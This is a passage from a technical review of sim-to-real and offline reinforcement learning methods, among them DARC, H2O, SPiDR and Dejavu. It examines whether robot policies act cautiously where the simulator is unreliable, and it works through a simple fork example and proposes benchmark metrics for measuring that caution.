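Many offline methods train several models of the real dynamics on the log and penalise actions for which the models disagree. This penalty is meant to grow where the log has little data, so it is better suited than an estimate of the gap between the simulator and reality to regions where the simulator can't be checked. According to *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), prediction errors outside the data usually correlate strongly with epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty caused by a lack of data.

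However, disagreement between the models measures how little can be learned about reality from the log, not how wrong the simulator is. Models trained only on detours might predict success rates of 20%, 60% and 95% for the shortcut, and they would disagree just as much whether or not the simulator was right. The robot takes the detour if the penalty on the shortcut is above 1.4. Choosing the penalty's strength therefore means guessing how likely the simulator is to be right.

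*Generative Support Realignment for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies more heavily on a learned model. For states that appear in the source data but not in the target data, it generates transitions meant to follow the target's dynamics. This improved performance substantially on a HalfCheetah whose body differed greatly between the two datasets, while reusing source transitions directly helped only a little. But the generated outcomes are still extrapolations, and there are no real data in those states to check them.

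### A second simulator

Where the log has no data, a more accurate simulator can check a less accurate one. Suppose the two success rates for the shortcut start out equally likely. If the real rate is 30%, the better simulator reveals the problem with probability d, and if the shortcut is good, it never shows a problem. When it shows no problem, the probability that the shortcut is good rises to 1/(2 − d), which passes the 77% threshold only if d is at least about 70%. If both simulators leave out the slippery surface, d is zero and their agreement leaves the probability at 50%.

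Sifaou and Simeone's multi-fidelity method chooses simulators by information per unit of cost. If no simulator reaches 1/√(remaining budget) on this measure, the method uses the most accurate one. This threshold is lower when more of the budget remains.

This method allocates limited simulation but doesn't test the simulators against reality outside the log. Sifaou and Simeone's three test simulators had errors only in gravity, each of a different size. An error that all three shared, such as a missing damper, would not show up as disagreement between them.

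### Searching for the policy that exploits the simulator

Dann and colleagues train a simulator against the policies that could exploit it. Their objective is

minimise over simulators: the largest value of |real return − simulated return| over policies

At the fork, this difference is 6 for a policy that takes the shortcut and 0 for one that takes the detour, so this objective penalizes only the shortcut.

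Dann and colleagues prove that finding the worst policy is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose reward is the simulator's one-step error, which a learned critic measures. Their method collects real data in the states that policy visits, retrains the simulator and repeats, and they prove that this process converges.

With a fixed log of detours, the one-step error on the shortcut is unknown, so nothing steers the search toward it. The method helps only when someone can collect more real data.

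### Collecting real data where the policy will go

A few real attempts can decide a choice as simple as the fork. Suppose the two success rates are equally likely at first. Each success triples the odds that the shortcut is good, and each fall divides them by seven. The robot should take the shortcut only if the odds are at least about 3.3 to 1, so one success is slightly too few and two are enough.

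The first attempt earns 1.6 less reward on average than the detour, and a second attempt after a success loses another 0.1. If the robot switches to the shortcut only after two successes in a row, it gains 0.36 per later trip on average. These gains make up for the reward lost in testing after about five trips, unless a fall does much more harm than losing a reward.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, planned their data collection similarly for a two-legged robot weighing about 19 kg. They wanted it to walk with a 15 kg payload and on oil-covered ground, both outside the range of its original simulator training. For each condition, they ran 20 policies on the robot and recorded about 30 minutes of data. The policies came from a pool of 320 versions saved during simulator training, some only partly trained.

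They used these data to adapt a learned model of the dynamics, then trained the policy further inside the model. The training algorithm limits how much the policy can change in each update, so with few updates the policy stays close to where it started. The real data therefore only have to cover behaviour near the starting policy, and policies that close are also controllable enough to run on the robot. This reverses the usual order, in which the log exists first and the policy then moves away from it. A simulator-trained robot at the fork would record shortcuts, because its policy takes them.

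Collecting data with many different policies helped a great deal. A model trained on data from a single policy predicted that a new policy would walk stably, but that policy collapsed immediately in the full simulator. Dai and colleagues call this hallucination. In another simulated test, they kept the amount of data at 40,000 transitions and varied the number of policies that collected it. The final policy's normalised return was 0.15 with data from one policy, 0.42 with 50 and 0.90 with 320.

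They also penalised uncertainty, measured as disagreement among the model's prediction heads. These are the success rates in simulation:

| Uncertainty penalty | Heavy payload | Low friction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 77.6% |
| Moderate | 97.0% | 93.6% |
| Ten times stronger | 83.4% | 60.4% |

The moderate penalty did best in both conditions, and the strong penalty did worse than no penalty. This fits the fork example, where trust and caution both have drawbacks, but Dai and colleagues could find the right strength only because they had a simulated target for testing. The length of practice runs inside the model mattered even more. With low friction, runs of 100 steps led to 93.6% success, while runs of 1,000 steps led to 12.6%, probably because the model's errors accumulated.

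The alternatives show that neither caution nor real data is enough by itself. In tests in a different simulator, a policy trained over a range of physics wide enough to include both the payload and the slippery floor walked on its knees, which Dai and colleagues counted as failure. Another approach used the same recorded data to correct the simulator's payload and friction values. It succeeded 96% of the time with the payload but never on the slippery floor, where it estimated the friction coefficient at 0.89 instead of 0.25. The adapted policy succeeded at least 97% of the time in both conditions.

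On the real robot, the original policy failed all five trials in each condition. The adapted policy succeeded in four of five with the payload and in all five on the oil. Five trials are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Dai and colleagues also didn't repeat the hardware test with data from a single policy, so the evidence that variety prevents hallucination comes only from simulation.

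## Do these policies act cautiously where the simulator cannot be trusted?

A few experiments use measures that are closer to caution than average return is. They give some evidence that reward penalties make policies avoid situations where the simulator cannot be trusted, but very little evidence on whether value estimates are cautious or policies behave safely.

### Are the value estimates cautious?

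H2O can lower the right value estimates only if its estimated gap is large where the simulator is wrong. Niu and colleagues tested this by distorting HalfCheetah's simulated actions, with larger distortions at higher speeds. The estimated gap was large at high speeds only late in training. The test was demanding because HalfCheetah earns more reward for running faster, so training pushes the policy toward the states where the simulated physics is worst.

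Even late in training, the estimates show only where the penalty falls, not whether it is large enough. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues compared CQL's value estimates with the returns its policies earned, but neither the H2O paper nor the H2O+ paper reports this comparison. The stand-in for reality was an ordinary simulation, so the comparison would have taken little effort. It would also have been useful, because H2O deliberately raises some values above their targets and the proof that it keeps others low contains an error.

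In studies of related methods, Lyu and colleagues found that PAR severely overestimated values on robotic-hand tasks, and Hemo and colleagues measured the accuracy of value estimates for a simulated humanoid. Neither result covers H2O's penalty. Niu and colleagues compared the returns of soft actor-critic and H2O policies in simulation and on a real robot, and found that a high simulated return didn't guarantee a high real one. But this comparison tests the simulator rather than the Q-function.

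### Drifting toward the simulator's errors and back

The best direct evidence of avoidance comes from DARC. Eysenbach and colleagues recorded the reward correction Δr while training the robot arm whose joint worked only in the simulator. For the first 100,000 steps, they computed Δr but left it out of the reward. Δr fell steadily, which means the policy increasingly used transitions that were unlikely in the target environment as it learned to rely on the joint that would be broken there.

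They then added Δr to the reward, and the trend reversed. After about a million steps, Δr was near zero, so the classifiers could no longer tell the arm's simulated movements from real ones.

The trace has two weaknesses as a measure of avoidance. It covers transitions in the simulator instead of visits in the target environment, and it comes from the same classifiers used to train the policy, so a policy could raise Δr by finding movements that the classifiers misjudge. But Eysenbach and colleagues also plotted the return in the target environment, which began to rise only after they switched on the correction. This suggests that the policy had stopped relying on the joint.

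A value near zero can also allow a large difference in safety between the simulator and reality. If the dynamics gaps along an episode add up to ε, the probability of any event, such as a fall, differs between the two by at most √(ε/2). This is Pinsker's inequality, which DARC's proof also uses. The shortcut's gap of 0.79 allows a difference of 63 percentage points, and the true difference in fall rates is 60 points. An average gap of 0.01 per step would look like zero on a plot of Δr, but over the arm's 100-step episodes it adds up to 1 and allows a difference of 71 points.

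Avoidance also needs somewhere else to go, which the arm had but a robot under heavier gravity does not.

### A humanoid that learns to stay standing

Eysenbach and colleagues also tried DARC where the simulator and the target environment differed in when episodes ended. A humanoid's episode always lasted 300 steps in the simulator, but in the target environment it ended as soon as the robot fell. They set the task reward to zero, so the policy maximised only Δr and the entropy bonus.

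DARC's policy stayed upright for nearly the whole episode, while policies trained on the zero reward alone, in either environment, fell immediately. The end of an episode counts as part of the dynamics, so a simulated robot that falls and keeps moving makes transitions that the target environment doesn't allow. DARC penalises those transitions, so the policy learns to avoid falling without a reward for standing.

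Eysenbach and colleagues concluded that safety may emerge from this kind of adaptation. The experiment is encouraging, but it was easy in one respect because the robot lost no reward by standing still. If running fast had earned a large reward, the outcome would have depended on the scale of that reward, as it does at the fork.

The policy also needed evidence of falls in the target environment. DARC keeps collecting target data during training, so its classifiers can learn from episodes that end in a fall. A fixed log from a careful operator may contain no falls, so engineers who want the same caution from a log should keep failed runs and emergency stops in it.

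### Two studies of a balancing robot

Niu and colleagues tested H2O on a real robot that balances on two wheels, first in 2022 and again in the H2O+ study. The results for H2O were nearly opposite:

| | 2022 study | H2O+ study |
|---|---|---|
| Real transitions | 100,000 per task | 16,588, about 90 seconds of control |
| H2O, standing still | Kept its balance | Fell within 3 seconds |
| Log alone, standing still | CQL fell at about 12 seconds | IQL stayed up for over 30 seconds |
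| H2O+, standing still | – | Stayed up for over 30 seconds |
| Soft actor-critic and DARC, standing still | Fell soon after starting | Fell within 3 seconds |
| H2O, moving at 0.2 m/s | Followed the target speed | Fell within 4 seconds |
| Log alone, moving at 0.2 m/s | CQL went nearly twice as fast | IQL stayed up but rolled backwards |
| H2O+, moving at 0.2 m/s | – | Followed the target speed |

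IQL and H2O+ both kept the robot upright in the second study. Niu and colleagues report that H2O+ kept it within 0.2 metres of its starting point, while IQL let it swing as far as 1.6 metres. So the simulator seems to have improved control even where the log alone was enough to prevent a fall.

The smaller log may explain H2O's failure, since H2O also struggled with small logs in simulation, but other conditions changed too. The second robot weighed about 12 kg and stood on a furry carpet that sagged under its wheels, and the 2022 paper doesn't mention a carpet. The offline baseline also changed from CQL to IQL, so the two studies don't show whether CQL would have stayed up on the carpet. The 2022 results show one recorded episode per method, and the H2O+ paper doesn't give the number of trials. H2O's results have differed across three setups. It stayed up in the 2022 test, fell almost at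 once in the H2O+ test, and became unstable after about 15 seconds in Chen and colleagues' 2025 test on an 8 kg robot.

The 2022 returns may overstate H2O's lead. In the standing task, the robot earned 30 points per step, minus small penalties for tilting, drifting and using torque, so its return mostly measures how long it stayed up. In the moving task, it earned 15 points per step with similar penalties, and H2O returned 116,289 to CQL's 59,761. At the stated 200 steps per second, CQL needed at least 19.9 seconds to earn its return, which matches the paper's rule of ending the episode after 20 seconds of steady movement. H2O needed at least 38.8 seconds. Unless the step rate differed, H2O's episode ran about twice as long, which alone could account for its lead.

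The same reward barely penalizes unsafe speed. A robot travelling at 0.4 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s loses (0.4 − 0.2)² = 0.04 points per step out of 15, or about 0.3%. CQL's policy could therefore go almost twice as fast as intended and still earn nearly the maximum reward per step.

Neither study strictly tests whether its policies act safely. When Niu and colleagues recorded their log in 2022, a person controlled the robot and kept it near balance, so the simulator was mostly unchecked at large tilts. The trials also didn't include a push or a tilted start to test recovery. Their results reflect both skill near balance, where there were real data, and avoidance of large tilts.

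This may help explain H2O's success in 2022. The simulator ignored the motors' dead zone, the range of small commands that produce no movement. Standing still requires many small commands, so the log contained plenty of evidence about this fault. The simulator also modelled sliding friction poorly, which probably matters more when the wheels slip during a recovery. A log of calm standing would contain much less evidence about the friction error.

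### Why a penalty may leave conduct unchanged

Suppose the robot has missed the turn for the detour and is already on the shortcut. It can walk normally or take short steps. In the simulator, short steps lower the success rate from 90% to 85%, because the robot sometimes runs out of time. On the real surface, they raise it from 30% to 60%.

| Correction | Normal steps | Short steps | Robot's choice |
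|---|---|---|---|
| None (simulated values) | 9 | 8.5 | Normal |
| Subtract the measured gap | 8.21 | 8.35 | Short |
| Capped reweighting | 7.5 | 8 | Short |
| Subtract 4 from both | 5 | 4.5 | Normal |
| True value | 3 | 6 | Short |

If the log contains enough attempts with both gaits, either correction leads the robot to choose the safer one. The reason is that the simulator is less wrong about short steps, with a gap of 0.15 compared with 0.79 for the other gait. Without real data on the shortcut, a method that penalizes unfamiliar states may lower the values of both gaits by the same amount. The penalty can be large enough to keep the robot off the shortcut, but a robot already on it would still choose the gait that the simulator favors.

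Slower or smaller movements also don't always have a smaller gap. A gap penalty favours actions that the simulator predicts well, whether or not they are safe. If the simulator correctly predicted that running had a 60% chance of ending in a fall, running would receive no gap penalty, and only the reward would discourage it.

The deployed policy doesn't use the gap either. DARC and H2O use their classifiers during training, and afterward the policy just maps the current state to an action. When a wheel starts to slip, the policy receives no signal that the simulator was wrong about this situation. An engineer could keep the visit classifier running as an alarm for unfamiliar states, but the robot would still need a safe action to take when the alarm went off.

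The wheel-legged robot can only control the torque on its two wheels, so it can't ask a person for help, and cutting the power would make it fall. To act safely, it would need a separate fallback controller or an extra action such as sitting down. The engineer would also need to know that the fallback works from the states where the robot might use it.

### Putting disagreement into a safety limit

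Another approach separates danger from reward. In a constrained problem, each step has a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 for a collision, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest return whose expected total cost stays below a limit. If the limit at the fork is a 20% chance of falling, it rules out a shortcut with a 70% chance, however large the reward for arriving. Dividing all rewards by five doesn't change which routes the limit allows, so this approach avoids DARC's reward-scale problem.

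The simulator can still underestimate the cost. It gives the shortcut a 10% chance of a fall, which is within the limit. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, therefore raise the simulated cost wherever several versions of the simulator disagree. SPiDR stands for "sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization". It starts from this bound:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + [γ × L / (1 − γ)] × average distance between simulated and real next states

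L limits how steeply the expected future cost can change from one state to another. Measuring the distance would require real data, so SPiDR replaces the last term with a quantity it can compute in simulation. At each step, it feeds the same state and action to several simulators with different physical parameters and adds up the variances of the next states. It then trains on

cost + λ × variance

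where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

At the fork, with success recorded as 1 and a fall as 0, the shortcut's variance is 0.09 if it succeeds 90% of the time on average across the simulators. The detour's variance is about 0.05. Any λ between about 1.1 and 3.2 raises the shortcut's cost past the limit but still allows the detour. However, the variance doesn't show how much the simulators differ, because ten simulators in which the shortcut succeeds 90% of the time give about the same variance as nine in which it always succeeds and one in which it always fails. Like PAR, SPiDR counts ordinary chance as simulator error. This matters less in nearly deterministic physics engines, where most of the variance comes from the different parameters.

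The theory assumes that the real physics is close to the average of the randomised simulators. If they all leave out the slippery surface, it can't make their predictions differ. The differences can still be useful if they happen to be large where the shared error is large. In one experiment, As and colleagues trained a car in a simplified driving model and tested it in a simulation that added tyre forces and motor dynamics. Of the four methods, only SPiDR stayed within the safety limit, perhaps because its penalty led to slower driving.

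The SPiDR paper also measures how far the simulated cost fell short of the cost in the test environment, which is close to a direct test of cautious valuation. Ordinary domain randomisation, which trains across the same varied physics without the penalty, underestimated the cost more than SPiDR did on all six simulated tasks. SPiDR's penalty was large enough to cover the shortfall on all six, though with almost no margin on the walking humanoid task.

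As and colleagues ran each policy five times on a remote-controlled car and ten times on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. For the Go1, they limited the number of steps in which any joint entered the outer quarter of its range, where the legs might collide. SPiDR stayed within the limit on both machines. Ordinary randomisation met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the hardware. With a third method, RAMU, the Go1 completed only 12% of its trials and fell in the rest, while with SPiDR it completed all of them. But RAMU had trained in a single version of the simulator, so the comparison partly shows the benefit of randomisation itself.

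Two simpler fixes failed. Randomising the simulated car's throttle over a range four times as wide didn't make ordinary randomisation safe. Training for a stricter limit than the real one lowered the real car's cost, but not enough, even with a limit of zero. A stricter limit applies equally everywhere, whereas SPiDR's penalty varies with the state and action.

SPiDR still needs a well-chosen λ. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large value on the real system and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the limit. The first trial is safe only if the initial guess is large enough, and later trials use real experience to recover performance. The penalty can also discourage a policy from going where the task requires. For example, when the task is to swing a pole upright and balance it, the simulators' predictions differ most near the upright position that the policy has to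 reach.

A more recent method, from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), tries to recover the returns lost to this caution by starting from policies trained with SPiDR and continuing to learn in the target environment. In every task where the simulator and target differed, it reached nearly the best possible returns without exceeding the cost limit during learning. It needs new experience from the target, so it can't be used with only a fixed log.

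*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) uses a learned dynamics model to make existing offline methods more cautious when the logs contain few accidents. According to its analysis, this never makes the policy less safe, however wrong the model is. But a poor model can add caution in safe states and miss dangerous ones. A badly estimated dynamics gap would have the same effect.

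### Checking a policy before releasing it

Training methods can't certify that a particular policy is safe on a particular machine. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) adds a separate test for this. Its method, Dejavu, uses real episodes from a policy that is already running safely to estimate how much cost a new policy would have incurred. Dejavu weights each recorded cost by the new policy's probability of the actions taken up to that point, divided by the old policy's probability of the same actions.

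Suppose the robot's current policy takes the shortcut 20% of the time and a new one would take it half the time. Falls on the shortcut then count 2.5 times and falls on the detour 0.625 times:

0.2 × 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.625 = 0.375

This is the new policy's true fall rate. The current policy's rate is 18%, within the 20% limit, and the simulator predicts only 7.5% for the new one. The new policy would therefore pass if judged by the simulator, but it would fail the test. The estimate doesn't use the simulator, so errors in its physics can't make the estimate wrong. A poor simulator only results in candidate policies that fail the test or need more real data to pass.

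Dejavu approves a policy only when an upper confidence bound on its cost is below the limit. Tangri and Calliess divide a fixed error budget among all future tests, so that the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy stays below 10% in their experiments, however many updates follow. They compared four methods on three simulated tasks, with 20 training runs each and simulators that they had deliberately made too optimistic:

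| Method | Source of training experience | Test before deployment | Stayed within the cost limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation | Live target | No | Often not | Highest |
| SPiDR | Randomised simulators | No | Yes | Below Dejavu |
| High-confidence policy improvement | Recorded target data | Yes | Yes | Barely improved |
| Dejavu | Simulator | Yes | Yes | Highest of the three safe methods |

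SPiDR used no target data for training, while the other methods had up to 10 million target steps. But Tangri and Calliess tuned SPiDR's penalty separately for each target, which an engineer without access to the target couldn't do. They didn't need to tune Dejavu this way.

The test works only for behaviour that the old policy sometimes shows. If the robot never takes the shortcut, its episodes contain nothing to reweight, and if it takes the shortcut once in a hundred trips, each fall there counts 50 times for the new policy. Weights also multiply over an episode. A new policy that is 5% more likely to choose each recorded action has a weight of about 130 after 100 steps. Dejavu caps the weights, and its guarantee assumes that none of them reaches the cap, since capped weights underestimate the cost. New policies therefore have to stay close to the old one. The test also requires the old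 policy's action probabilities, which a log of human driving doesn't provide.

Even a correct guarantee of this kind limits only the average cost from the usual starting states, so a policy can meet the limit and still behave terribly in rare episodes.

### How to test for caution

Benchmarks give researchers little reason to measure any of this. Lyu and colleagues recommend two metrics in *ODRL*, the return in the target environment and a normalised version of the same return. Four other measurements would separate the kinds of caution and show what they cost:

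| Property | Measurement | Example at the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious valuation | Estimated value minus the discounted return earned from the same state and action in the target | A shortcut valued at 5 that earns 3 is overvalued by 2 |
| Avoidance | Share of deployed steps where the true gap is above a set level | Share of trips that take the shortcut |
| Safe conduct | Falls in episodes that start inside the region, with a hazard missing from the simulator | 70% with normal steps, 40% with short steps |
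| Cost of caution | Return lost where the simulator was right | 1.4 per trip if the real shortcut succeeds 90% of the time |

Many of these algorithms include an entropy bonus in their Q-values, so for the first measurement the experimenter should remove it from the Q-values or add it to the returns. The experimenter should also report visits and errors separately for contradicted and unchecked regions, since a method can do well in one and fail in the other.

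An experiment can use a second simulation in place of reality, as most existing ones do, so that the simulator's errors are known. The experimenter deletes one region from the log, trains the policy once, and tests it in two versions of the second simulation. The simulator is right about the deleted region in one version and wrong about it in the other. The log is the same for both versions, so the same policy faces both tests, and a method can't do well on both by always trusting the simulator or always avoiding regions missing from the log. The experimenter should fix the penalty's strength before seeing either result, and run the same tests on a policy trained without the penalty and on one trained from the log alone.

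Tests on hardware would need far more trials than these studies ran. After ten trials without a fall, the true fall rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 10% takes 29 trials in a row without a fall.
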